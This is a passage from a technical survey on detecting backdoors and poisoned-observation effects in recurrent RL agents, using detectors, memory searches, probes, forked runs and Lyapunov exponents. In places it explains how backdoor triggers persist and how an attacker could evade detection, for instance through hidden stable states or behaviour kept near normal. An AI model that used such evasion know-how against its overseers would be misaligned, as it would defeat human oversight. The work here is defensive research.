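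Two detection methods published in 2026 look for signs of a backdoor while an agent is running. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) recorded 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fitted a statistical model to the agent's normal behaviour. At each later step, the model scores how unfamiliar the current combination of observation and action is. In the four games from the *BACKDOORL* experiment, it scored a backdoored step higher than a normal one about 86% of the time.

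The victims in these games included LSTM agents, but the tests did not examine lasting memory. Once a trigger had appeared, Guo and Huang left it on until the game ended, and they scored only the first four steps. They chose this short window because a robot typically needed at least ten bad steps in a row to fail, so a warning within four steps would come early enough to prevent it. The results do not show whether the method would detect an agent that saw a trigger 200 steps ago and still holds it in memory.

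*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that an agent assigns to its actions with averages from clean runs. In single-agent games, if the difference is too large for five steps in a row, the system starts replacing some of the agent's actions with typical ones from those runs. In three of the *BACKDOORL* games, this raised the victims' win rates after a trigger from 16–19% to 37–50%, about as high as without a trigger.

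Yu and colleagues also tested a trigger in which a patch moves around the four corners of the screen over four consecutive steps. The defended agents recovered about 98% of the performance they had lost. But the researchers do not say whether their agents were recurrent, and an agent that receives the last four frames as input could recognise this trigger without any memory. They have not yet tested attackers who deliberately keep the agent's behaviour close to normal.

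Both methods rely on an agent's actions, so they could detect nothing in a T-maze until the agent reached the crossroads. They would probably also miss a false pulse in the signal-copying network. Copying the first signal is normal behaviour for that network and is wrong only because the true setting is "off". An overseer has to examine the memory state itself to find such memories before they matter.

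### Searching the memory directly

An overseer can search for lasting memories with the simulation test for the echo state property, which runs many copies of the network on the same inputs. These inputs should be neutral, carrying no information about the fact the network might be holding, such as blank frames, a constant sensor reading or the view along an empty corridor. It is best to start with weak inputs, because strong ones can erase the memory the overseer is looking for. For example, the test would miss the one-neuron memory if every input were 0.6.

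By starting the copies from many different memory states, as Ceni and colleagues did with their 500-neuron network, the overseer can see whether the network can hold a difference between them at all. The starting states should include both random ones and some recorded during normal operation. This part of the search doesn't require the overseer to guess what a trigger looks like, so it could reveal the second goal of a backdoored agent like that of Yang and colleagues even if no test input contained the patch.

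The overseer must then check whether any observation can move the memory from one stable response to another. If a designer clips the inputs of the one-neuron memory to ±0.5, the memory still has two stable states, but no permitted input can move it from one to the other. To test for such a switch, the overseer starts from a normal memory state, inserts a false observation and returns to neutral inputs.

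The false observations should vary in size, direction, duration and timing. In the one-neuron example, a search that tried only one false reading at a time, down to −1.5, would find nothing, even though two readings of −1.5 in a row flip the memory. The overseer should also include ordinary sequences from unfamiliar surroundings, because one such sequence switched the grid-world agent's goal.

After the false observation, the run has to continue long enough for the memory to settle. In the one-neuron example, single readings of −1.914 and −1.916 lead to opposite outcomes, but five steps later both states are still within 0.04 of zero. The run that recovers takes 14 steps to come within 0.001 of its resting state, compared with five after a reading of −1.5. Ceni and colleagues found a more extreme case in a two-neuron network whose input switched at random between two values. Two runs that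 began 10⁻¹¹ apart, very close to the boundary between two stable responses, stayed together for about 230 steps before they separated.

Finally, the overseer groups the runs by the stable response they reach. If the inputs vary, the stable responses keep changing, so the overseer compares the memory states of different runs at the same step. These states should be almost identical within a group and remain clearly different between groups. One group suggests an echo index of 1, and two groups suggest an index of 2.

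Runs can also look like separate groups when a memory is only fading slowly. For example, runs of the neuron x(t) = tanh(x(t−1) + u(t)) could still look separate after 1,000 steps with zero input. Repeating the test with a continuation ten times as long helps to distinguish slow forgetting from permanent memory, because the distance between truly separate responses levels off instead of continuing to fall. In other networks, the runs may not form groups. A memory that adds up its inputs can hold any value, so every run ends in a different place.

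If a search finds two groups, the overseer can sometimes prove that they will never merge by finding a region of memory states that the network cannot leave under any permitted input. Ceni and colleagues did this for their two-neuron network. Once the second neuron's state is above 0.54, it stays above 0.54 under both possible inputs, and once it is below −0.54, it stays below. They also showed that all runs within each region converge. This proves, as no simulation could, that the network keeps the two memories apart for any sequence of these inputs, however long.

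### What a search can miss

A search that finds only one stable response may have missed others. Suppose that 1% of starting states lead to a hidden response. A search with 100 random starts would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of finding it, the overseer would need about 300 starts. If only one starting state in a million led to it, the overseer would need about three million.

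Such small fractions are quite possible in networks with many neurons. In a memory with 20 entries, a region that covers half the range of every entry takes up about a millionth of the total volume. The random starts would probably all miss it, but an attacker who knows the weights could look for it directly.

False observations are even harder to sample. There are far more possible images than anyone could try, and random noise will almost never produce a particular coloured patch. An optimiser can improve the odds by searching for memory states or inputs that keep two runs from converging, as Miller and Hardt did with their language networks. To rule out lasting memories, the overseer needs a proof that covers every memory state and every permitted input, such as the contraction bound.

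## Measuring how much of a past input remains in memory

When a search finds nothing and no proof is available, an overseer can still measure how much of an input from k steps ago can be recovered from the memory state. Herbert Jaeger introduced the standard measure for echo state networks, called memory capacity, in the early 2000s. Network designers usually want a high score, but a high score at a long delay should concern an overseer because a false input could last as long as a true one.

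### The delay curve

The tester feeds the network a long sequence of random numbers, each independent of the others, and records the memory state x(t) at every step. For a chosen delay k, the tester then fits a linear readout, a weighted sum of the units, that comes as close as possible to the input u(t−k). The score at that delay is the squared correlation between this reconstruction and the true input. With the best weights, it equals

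1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the input)

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the readout does no better than guessing the average input. Scoring every delay gives the delay curve, and adding up the scores gives the total memory capacity. Some researchers start the sum at delay 1, but the totals here include delay 0, the input that has just arrived.

For the one-number memory x(t) = a x(t−1) + u(t), the curve follows from a short calculation. If the inputs have variance 1, an input from k steps ago contributes a^(2k) to the variance of the memory. All inputs together contribute 1 + a² + a⁴ + … = 1/(1 − a²). The score at delay k is the input's share of the whole:

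a^(2k) (1 − a²)

| a | Score at delay 0 | Score at delay 10 | Score at delay 100 | Delays that make up half the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.023 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | first 4 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0027 | first 35 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | first 347 | 1 |

The total is 1 for every a between 0 and 1, so it doesn't measure how long an input stays in memory. The curve shows duration because a slower memory spreads the same total over more delays.

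The height of the curve can understate how much of a false reading remains. At a = 0.999, the score after 100 steps is only 0.0016, although 90% of the false reading is still there. The score is low because hundreds of other inputs are stored in the same number, which makes any one of them hard to recover. The rate at which the curve falls is more useful. The score at delay 100 divided by the score at delay 0 is 0.82, and the square root of that is 0.90, the fraction of the error that remains.

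### Why the total reveals so little

If the inputs are independent, the scores of all past inputs add up to at most N, the number of units. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) proved this for a wide class of networks in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*. They first rescaled the memory so that its N units are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Together, the past inputs can account for at most all of each unit's variance, which is 1 per unit and N in total.

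For a linear network, x(t) = A x(t−1) + C u(t), they found that the total equals the rank of the controllability matrix, under mild conditions on A. This matrix has the columns C, AC, …, A^(N−1)C, and its rank is the number of linearly independent columns. An input of size 1 enters the memory as C and becomes A^k C after k steps, so each column is what remains of the input after a given number of steps. If two units both keep 0.9 of their old value and receive the same input, they always hold the same number, so the rank and the total are 1. If the second unit keeps 0.5 instead, the total is 2.

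Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution give a rank of N with probability 1. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024) conclude in *Memory of recurrent networks* that optimising the total of such a network is pointless, because it is already at its maximum. But networks with the same total can forget at very different rates. The table compares three linear networks of ten units. In the delay line, each unit passes its value to the next, and the last unit's value drops out. In the two rings, each unit multiplies its value by a fixed factor before passing it on, and the last unit passes its value back to the first.

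| Network | Score at delays 0–9 | Score at delays 10–19 | Score at delays 100–109 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay line | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ring, factor 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.11 | below 10⁻⁹ | 10 |
| Ring, factor 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.024 | 10 |

A false input leaves the delay line completely after ten steps, while the second ring still holds more than a third of it after 100.

The delay curve also doesn't show whether an error grows before it fades. In the two-unit memory described earlier, a weight of 10 between the units let a false observation grow 39-fold in the first unit. With a weight of 0.001, the same error would never exceed 0.004 in that unit. When the input enters through the second unit, both versions have the same delay curve, because the readout can multiply the first unit's value by 10,000 to make up for the smaller weight. Gonon and colleagues proved more generally that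 reversible linear changes to the memory leave the scores unchanged.

### Why published estimates are often wrong

Many published estimates of the total memory capacity of linear networks contradict the theory. Ballarin and colleagues trace the discrepancy to numerical errors, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

Simulations that are too short lead to overestimates. An input that has left no trace will still correlate slightly with the memory by chance, and because the score squares the correlation, these chance results do not cancel out. With N units and T recorded inputs, the score at a long delay k is too high by about N/(T − k). For 100 units and 1,000 inputs, the error at delay 500 is 0.2, which an overseer could easily mistake for a lasting memory. Summed over the first 500 delays, the error adds about 69 to a true total of 100. With 10,000 inputs, it adds about 5.

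Underestimates of memory come from rounding errors. The usual formula requires inverting the matrix of covariances between the units. In most random networks, the vectors C, AC, A²C and so on soon point in nearly the same directions, so the memory hardly varies in some other directions. Once the variance in a direction falls below the computer's rounding error, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, it can't be distinguished from zero and the inverse becomes unreliable. This problem is much smaller in random orthogonal networks. Some researchers mistook such numerical differences for real differences in memory and recommended particular designs, such as sparse networks. Singh and colleagues also write that random sparse reservoirs reach only about 0.6 of the maximum in practice. For a linear reservoir with independent inputs, a shortfall like that would be a numerical error.

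Ballarin and colleagues avoid computing the inverse. They write C, AC, A²C and so on as the columns of a matrix K, stopping when further columns would be negligible. They compute its singular value decomposition, K = UΣWᵀ, in which the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. The diagonal entries of WWᵀ are the scores at successive delays. They also prove that the true curve of a linear network does not depend on the input weights C, so they repeat the calculation with 1,000 random choices of C and average the results. The averaged curves fell steadily, as they should in theory, and summed to the full total.

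This method works only for linear networks. For a trained nonlinear agent, the overseer has to run a simulation with many more inputs than the network has units. Fitting a readout to an unrelated random sequence shows how high a score can be by chance.

### Allowing for noise

The full total of a linear network includes traces too faint for any real readout to use. Fisher memory allows for this by assuming that random noise of variance σ² enters every unit at every step. It measures how sensitive the noisy memory state is to a small change in the input from k steps ago:

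F(k) = (A^k C)ᵀ R⁻¹ (A^k C), where R = σ² (I + AAᵀ + A²(A²)ᵀ + …)

Here A^k C is the trace the input has left, and R is the covariance of the accumulated noise. For the one-number memory, F(k) = a^(2k) (1 − a²)/σ².

Fisher memory shows how well anyone could later detect a false reading. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a reading that is wrong by d shifts the memory by d√F(k) standard deviations. Suppose an observer knows all the other inputs, sees the memory once, and considers poisoning as likely as not. The observer's best possible guess is right with probability Φ(d√F(k)/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a = 0.99 and a noise level of σ = 0.1, the observer can detect a reading that is wrong by 1 with 76% accuracy immediately and 60% accuracy after 100 steps. If the reading is wrong by 10, accuracy is still 99.5% after 100 steps.

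Ballarin and colleagues prefer memory capacity because Fisher memory ignores the readout and depends on the input weights. For an overseer, both are reasons to use Fisher memory. Doubling the input weights doubles the damage a false reading does to the memory. Fisher memory then rises fourfold, but the delay curve of a linear network doesn't change. A measure that ignores the readout also makes sense if the agent might later use any part of its memory.

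### Nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, the result also depends on the size of the test inputs. In *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) studied networks whose units, much like tanh units, respond linearly near zero and level off far from it. Each input was randomly +s or −s. When s was small enough, the units responded linearly and the total memory capacity was N. When s was large enough, every input pushed all the units to their limits and erased what came before, so the total was 1. They conclude that memory capacity has no practical value for comparing networks.

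A test with strong inputs would therefore make the network appear to forget within one step. As in the search for lasting memories, the overseer should use test inputs as weak as the weakest the agent will receive.

A linear readout can also miss information that the network stores in another form. If a memory stores the square of an input that is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the linear score is zero, because the square has no correlation with the input itself. Researchers therefore extended the measure to information processing capacity, which also scores how well nonlinear functions of past inputs can be reconstructed, such as the product of the last two inputs. *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* uses products of Legendre polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another for uniform inputs. The stored square would score 1 on the second polynomial,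 (3u² − 1)/2. The total over all such functions is again at most N, so a network that stores more nonlinear information has less room for linear information.

In many agents, another network processes each observation before it reaches the recurrent memory. *A refined information processing capacity metric* reports that any nonlinear processing of this kind distorts the scores, and gives a correction that separates the memory's contribution from that of the earlier processing. An overseer who reads only some of the neurons should also expect each additional neuron to add less information. *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity* (2025) links this to correlated activity among neurons, since a new neuron then mostly repeats what the others already contain.

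### Inputs that are not independent

Real observations usually resemble the ones before them, which inflates the scores. *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks* (Marzen, 2017) studied inputs whose correlation falls by about 10% with each step between them. A one-unit memory that holds only the latest input can still reconstruct the one from ten steps earlier with a score of 0.14, because the two are correlated. Yet a false reading would leave this memory after one step. For such correlated inputs, Gonon and colleagues' limit rises from 1 to about 20 per unit. An overseer using realistic recordings can add small independent random changes to them, then try to reconstruct those changes instead of the observations.

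Structure in the inputs can also let a network hold more values than it has units. Charles, Yin and Rozell (2017), in *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks*, gave random linear networks 40 input streams for 100 steps, or 4,000 values. When only a few of these values were nonzero, they could recover the whole history accurately from far fewer than 4,000 units. Their decoder chose the simplest input history that could have produced the final memory state. The number of units required grows in proportion to the number of nonzero values, but only slowly with the length of the history. The method also worked when the streams were strongly correlated, but it failed, with errors of about 100%, when the inputs were combinations of a few smooth waves.

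Such a decoder can find a rare event like a single false reading in an otherwise predictable stream. The limit of N applies only to the total score of linear readouts, so it does not show that a small memory has lost a particular false input.

### Random inputs and deliberate ones

The delay curve averages over random inputs, but an attacker can choose an unusual one. For example, when the neuron x(t) = tanh(2x(t−1) + u(t)) rests at 0.9575 and receives random inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, its score is about 0.97 at delay 0, 0.03 at delay 1 and below 0.001 at delay 2. A single false reading of −3 flips it to a negative value for as long as later inputs stay weak, even though the curve suggests a memory of one or two steps. Memory capacity isn't strictly defined for this neuron, because the definition requires the echo state property, which the neuron lacks. An overseer should therefore check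 for several stable responses before relying on the curve.

The scores also measure what somebody could reconstruct from the memory, which may differ from what the agent uses. For the correlated inputs above, Marzen found that a one-unit network has its highest memory capacity as *a* approaches 1, when it stores the average of everything it has received. Its forecasts of future inputs are then no better than a constant guess, so an agent trained to forecast would have no reason to use that memory. Conversely, in a T-maze, a faint trace of the first observation may decide which way the agent turns, even if the memory score is low.

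### Training a probe for past poisoning

An overseer can test whether poisoning is detectable from the memory state instead of reconstructing the whole input. This requires a probe, a small classifier that takes a single memory state and outputs "poisoned" or "clean".

1. Take many recorded runs and choose a random step in each. From there, run the agent once with the true observation and once with a false one, then give both copies the same inputs.
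2. Save both memory states k steps later, for every delay k of interest.
3. Set some of the runs aside. Train a separate probe for each delay on the remaining ones.
4. Measure each probe's accuracy on the runs set aside, and plot it against k.

Half of the states come from poisoned runs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The chance level is less obvious in other set-ups. Illium, Schillman and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small networks to reproduce one of the last inputs of a random sequence. A plain recurrent network with five cells reliably learned to reproduce the fifth-last input. For the ninth- and tenth-last, its average error stayed at about 0.25 in most runs. A network with no memory could achieve the same error by always answering 0.5, because the inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

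The probe's accuracy on its own training data is not evidence that the input remains in memory, because in a network with 500 units, a linear probe can usually separate 501 training states perfectly, whatever their labels. The overseer should repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, which should give about 50% accuracy on the runs set aside. With 1,000 independent test states, accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If the overseer tests 100 delays, about three will reach 53% by chance.

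Two further controls help explain high probe accuracy. In the first, the overseer replaces the true observation with another ordinary one. If the probe also classifies these swaps as poisoning, it has only learned to detect change. The second control, used when the agent's actions affect its later inputs, is a probe that receives only the current observation. It shows how much of the accuracy comes from the agent's changed surroundings.

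A probe's accuracy can be near 50% even when the agent has not recovered. Take the one-number memory with a = 0.99 and random, normally distributed inputs of variance 1. The probe doesn't receive the other inputs, so they act as noise and give the memory a standard deviation of about 7.1. If a false reading is wrong by 1, the best possible probe is right only 53% of the time immediately afterwards and 51% after 100 steps, when 37% of the error remains. For a reading wrong by 20, the figures are 92% and 70%. Comparing the two copies directly is far more sensitive, because the shared inputs cancel. The probe is most useful for an agent in operation, when the overseer has one memory state and no clean copy to compare it with. It can also detect dormant contamination, such as a false first observation in the T-maze, while the agent's actions still look normal.

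The type of probe matters too. If false readings are equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, they shift a linear memory in opposite directions. A linear probe draws a single boundary, so it can detect shifts in only one direction and is right at most 75% of the time. A probe that measures the distance from the usual memory state could approach 100% if the shifts are large. The overseer should therefore try both probes and test them on types of false observation they weren't trained on. Results should be reported separately for each type, because an average would hide the type that lasts longest, which an attacker would choose.

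If a probe succeeds, the overseer can check whether the agent uses what the probe found. One way is to shift a clean run's memory state in the direction the probe associates with poisoning and see whether the agent's actions change. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they altered their agent's goal cells by hand. If the actions don't change, the trace may have no effect, or it may affect only later actions, so the run has to continue until a decision could depend on it.

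## Comparing a poisoned run with a clean one

An overseer who can copy both the agent and its environment can compare the poisoned agent directly with a clean copy, without needing a probe. This usually means working in a simulator.

### Forking the run

1. Run the agent normally, stop at a chosen step, and save the full state of the agent and its environment.
2. Restore two copies. Give one of them the true observation and the other a false one.
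3. Continue both copies with the same random numbers.
4. At every later step, record how far apart their memory states, beliefs and action probabilities are. At the end, compare outcomes, such as total reward or whether the agent finished its task.
5. Repeat with other starting points and other false observations.

Saving the full state is difficult because a simulator's standard snapshot can omit parts of it. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested robot-arm agents in a simulator whose snapshot left out three things: an internal command of the gripper's controller, the latest observation, and the variables that set the position and appearance of fixtures. Without the gripper command, the first action after a restart could change by 0.148 on the robot's normalised scale. Without the fixture variables, some pixels differed by as much as 198 out of 255. An overseer could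 easily mistake either error for an effect of poisoning. If other agents share the scene, the snapshot must also include their memories, as it does in *CounterPlay* (2026), a training method for simulated drivers.

A simple check is to restore a copy, change nothing, and see whether it repeats the original run. Wu and colleagues used only snapshots that reproduced the original actions, final step and outcome.

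Using the same random numbers in both runs matters because many agents choose their actions partly by chance. Suppose the clean twin turns left with probability 0.9 and the poisoned copy with probability 0.7. If each compares the same random number with its own probability, they act differently 20% of the time, which is the effect of the poisoning. With separate random numbers they would differ 34% of the time, and even two identical clean copies would differ 18% of the time. Starting both copies from the same seed is not always enough. If one copy uses an extra random number, all its later numbers shift by one place, so it is safer to tie each number to a step and purpose.

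Some environments, such as live software services, never repeat exactly. The overseer can then run several poisoned copies and several clean ones and compare their averages. However, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which forks the runs of programming agents, warns that averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift. For example, if every restored copy starts with a slower server, running more copies will not remove the effect of the slower server.

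### Distances, tolerance and horizon

The entries of a memory state often have very different scales, so the overseer should divide each difference by that entry's standard deviation in normal operation. For action probabilities, a convenient distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives the 20% in the example above. For continuous actions such as motor torques, *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

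The tolerance should be larger than the differences that harmless changes cause, and it must be smaller than any difference that would matter in use. If no value meets both conditions, the distance is a poor choice for the task. To measure the harmless differences, the overseer can fork clean runs and add a little ordinary sensor noise to one copy. Wu and colleagues used a similar idea to decide when an attack had begun to work. They placed a patch of random pixels in the robot's view, recorded how much it changed the actions, and set a threshold that only 5% of these changes exceeded. They counted an attack as effective once its effect on the actions passed that threshold at two checks in a row.

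A test has to continue past the last decision that could depend on the false observation. Both copies need the same number of remaining steps, or the one with more time will seem to recover better. *CounterPlay* runs every branch to the original deadline, even if the driver under study finishes early, so that it measures effects on the other vehicles over the same period.

### Choosing the false observations

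Random false observations are easy to generate and show the typical effect. Realistic ones, such as a frozen camera image or a reading from the wrong moment, show the effects of ordinary faults. To find the worst case, an optimiser has to search the permitted range for the observation that keeps the two runs different for longest. The effect of an observation that causes a large immediate error may fade quickly, so the search should score the difference that remains after a delay.

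Whether the interference is random or optimised can greatly change the result. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of Dreamer agent, which use a recurrent memory to predict future events. They averaged the agents' scores on four control tasks over several strengths of interference. The agents achieved 86 to 91% of the maximum score when random noise affected every image, but only 51 to 61% when an optimiser chose changes of the same strength to make the agent's predictions conflict with what it inferred from the image.

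### Replaying inputs or letting each copy act

In an open-loop test, the overseer records the clean twin's inputs after the false observation and feeds them to both copies. If the inputs include the agent's last action, both copies receive the clean twin's action, even when the poisoned copy would have acted differently. Any difference that remains must be in the memory. Yoshihara and colleagues defined recovery time in this setting.

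In a closed-loop test, each copy acts in its own environment and receives the resulting observations, while outside events stay the same for both. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) compares controllers this way, keeping the recorded disturbances and random seeds fixed but letting each controller change its own state. Two copies of a drone, for instance, would meet the same gusts at the same times, though perhaps in different places.

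Replaying recorded observations can show a lasting difference in memory that would disappear if the agent's own actions determined what it saw. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, recorded the observations of a trained agent that kept repeating one route. They then started the network from 100,000 random memory states and fed it the recording on a loop for 1,000 steps. The memories settled into many different stable cycles. In most of these, the network chose actions that did not match the ones that had produced the recording. An agent taking those actions would have left the route and seen different observations, which would have broken the cycle.

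Closed-loop results are closer to real use but harder to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same optimised interference only to the first half of each run, scores fell to 69–76%, compared with 78–83% when they applied it only to the second half. They attribute the difference to contaminated memory. But early interference can also put the robot in a bad position and leave it more time to lose points. A replay test from the midpoint would show how much of the effect came from memory.

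### An error that agent and environment keep alive

An agent and its environment can each forget an error when they are alone and still preserve it together. Let x be the difference between the poisoned and clean runs in the agent's memory, and e the difference in their environments. At each step these become

x′ = 0.5x + e

e′ = 0.9e + gx

Without feedback between them, the agent's error shrinks by half each step and the environment's error shrinks by a tenth. g measures how strongly the agent's error affects the environment through its actions. The eigenvalues, which give the long-run growth factors, solve λ² − 1.4λ + 0.45 − g = 0. At g = 0.05, they are 0.4 and 1.

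The cause is a loop between the agent's memory and the environment. A constant memory error x would keep the environment's error at gx/(1 − 0.9) = 10gx, which would in turn keep the memory's error at 10gx/(1 − 0.5) = 20gx. At g = 0.05, 20gx equals x, so the error sustains itself.

| g | Larger eigenvalue | What happens to a memory error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | Below 1% after 7 steps |
| 0.02 | 0.945 | Below 1% after 40 steps |
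| 0.04 | 0.983 | Below 1% after 156 steps |
| 0.05 | 1 | Settles at 0.167 |
| 0.06 | 1.016 | Falls to about 0.2, then grows without limit |

A replay test would give the result in the top row every time, because it removes the effect of the agent's actions. At g = 0.05, the overseer would report recovery in seven steps, although a sixth of the error is permanent. Wiping the memory error later would hardly help, because the environment's remaining error of 0.083 would push the memory's error back up to 0.139.

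Feedback can also speed up recovery. At g = −0.05, the agent's actions counteract the environment's error. An error of 1 that starts in the environment falls below 1% in 15 steps, compared with 44 without feedback.

Wu and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind in robot arms. They used an optimiser to design a small patch that covered part of the camera images and disturbed the robot's actions. They left it in view for about two seconds after it took effect, removed it, and let the robot continue with clean images. For comparison, they used a patch of random pixels, and random action errors as large as those the optimised patch had caused. The table shows how often the robot still completed its task in two sets of ten tasks.

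| Interference before the clean period | Longer tasks | Goal-based tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Patch of random pixels | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Action errors in random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Action errors in one constant direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

Agents of this type choose actions from their current observations, so the lasting damage was in the positions of the arm and the objects. A replay test would have shown no effect, since the agent would have returned to normal as soon as it saw clean images. The damage was probably not permanent, as no object left the workspace and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps.

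### Lyapunov exponents

A Lyapunov exponent, λ, summarizes many paired runs as the average exponential rate at which a very small difference between the two runs in a pair grows or shrinks. A difference d becomes roughly d e^(λt) after t steps, so it halves about every 0.69/|λ| steps if λ is negative and doubles over the same interval if λ is positive.

To estimate λ, the overseer starts a second copy at a tiny distance d from the first, runs both for m steps, and measures the new distance d₁. The overseer then moves the second copy back towards the first, along the line between them, until they are a distance d apart again. After n rounds, the estimate is

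λ ≈ [ln(d₁/d) + ln(d₂/d) + … + ln(dₙ/d)] / (nm)

Without the rescaling, a growing difference would soon stop being small, and a shrinking one would disappear into rounding error. The early rounds are best discarded because their average rate can be misleading. In the coupled example with g = 0.05, the memory error falls from 1 to 0.167 in ten steps, an average rate of −0.18, but the true exponent is 0.

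As with recovery times, replay and closed loop give different exponents. In that example, replay gives ln 0.5 = −0.69 and the closed loop gives zero. An exponent of zero does not by itself show whether an error is permanent. Part of the error is permanent in this example, but the neuron x(t) = tanh(x(t−1) + u(t)) also has an exponent of zero under zero input, and it does forget, very slowly.

### Exponents of trained agents

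Ramesh and Ravindran measured exponents from the start of a task until the agent reached its goal (*Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The exponents were negative for three simple simulated robots, including a single pole on a cart (−0.16), and positive for four harder ones, including a cart with three linked poles (0.81).

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) ran a broader study, training three kinds of agent (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks. They estimated the exponents by starting with differences of 0.0001, rescaling them every 10 steps for 1,000 steps, and averaging the results over 20 starting states. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents in the three simplest tasks. All three kinds of agent had positive exponents in the four tasks with a walking or running robot. In one SAC run, changing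 the angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after about 50 steps.

Training Dreamer agents with a penalty for imagined futures that spread apart lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks but made it negative in only one.

| Task | Dreamer V3 | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 |
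| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 |

Young and Pugeault disturbed the robot's physical state, not the agent's memory, so these figures do not measure how long a recurrent memory holds an error. They do show that a false observation can have a lasting effect without staying in memory, because the robot's movement can amplify a single slightly wrong action.

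When the closed-loop exponent is positive, the overseer cannot expect the two runs to match again step by step, because even clean runs with a trivial difference would separate. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ as the time beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. This is about six steps for the walking task, but how long the runs take to separate also depends on the size of the initial difference. A difference of 0.0001 would take about 57 steps to reach 1. After that, it makes more sense to compare outcomes. In the three simplest tasks, the Dreamer agents' rewards converged again although their movements did not, because both runs stayed among states that earned high rewards.

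In a follow-up paper, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) trained finished agents further to follow their own best recorded run. For a SAC agent controlling a walking humanoid, the exponent fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, and the reward rose slightly. At the lower rate, a difference of 0.0001 would grow only about 30-fold in 1,000 steps, so the agent is nearly stable for a run of that length. The method worked less well for PPO agents, and on one walking task their exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526. Every exponent in the study remained positive.

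Li and colleagues, by contrast, measured mostly negative exponents in trained recurrent agents that navigated mazes or played video games, and positive exponents in untrained networks. The tasks may explain much of the difference from the walking robots. These agents choose from a short list of actions, and a tiny change in memory usually leaves the choice the same. Both copies then receive the same observations, so the closed-loop test is almost the same as a replay test.

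### What a negative exponent can miss

The exponent is calculated from very small differences, so a negative value shows only that differences shrink close to the path the overseer tested. Under zero input, the one-neuron memory x(t) = tanh(2x(t−1) + u(t)) has an exponent of about −1.79 at each of its two stable resting states, yet a single false observation of −3 can move it permanently from the positive state to the negative one. The same can happen in any network with several of the stable responses that Ceni and colleagues count. In Li and colleagues' agents, for example, the exponents were mostly negative, but one recording led to many different stable cycles.

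An average can also hide temporary growth. The exponent is negative (ln 0.9 = −0.11) for the two-unit memory in which an error first grew 39-fold. The exponent can also differ from one series of inputs to another.

The overseer should therefore also test large disturbances directly. Li and colleagues added random noise to their agents' memories. In most environments the memories soon returned to their earlier cycle, but in two games with many moving opponents or fish, the return took much longer. A deliberately chosen disturbance might instead have moved the memory to another cycle.

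### Reporting the results

Suppose 180 of 200 poisoned runs recover in about 20 steps and the other 20 are still outside the tolerance when the test ends after 1,000 steps. Averaging only the runs that recovered would give about 20 steps and leave out the most important result. The overseer should record the others as "more than 1,000 steps" and report the whole distribution, including the median of about 20 steps and the 10% of runs that had not recovered by the end. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark for robots that start from a disturbed position, likewise counts a run as failed if the robot has not completed its task when time runs out.

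A run that comes within the tolerance only shortly before it ends should also count as not recovered. For example, the overseer can require the copies to agree throughout the last 100 steps. The overseer should set this rule before seeing any results.

If chance affects the outcome, each false observation needs more than one pair of copies. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) runs several branches from every error an agent makes, some that continue from the error and some that undo it first. An error counts as recoverable if at least half of the continuing branches succeed. It counts as irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter of the continuing branches succeed and at least half of the branches that undo the error do. The paper labels the remaining errors "ambiguous" to avoid classifying them on weak evidence.

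To detect dormant effects, the overseer needs a delayed-cue test. At several delays after the false observation, the overseer copies both runs and gives the copies the observation that calls for the decision in question. In the T-maze, the overseer shows both copies the crossroads after 10, 40 and 100 steps and compares which way they turn. The original runs continue undisturbed. A curve of how often the decisions differ at each delay can stay high even while the agents' ordinary actions are identical. The test detects only effects on decisions the overseer thought to include.

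If all 300 independent runs recover, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 1%. With three failures, it would be about 2.6%. This is the same calculation as in the search for hidden stable responses. It assumes the runs are independent, so 300 false observations inserted into the same recorded run can't be counted as 300 runs.

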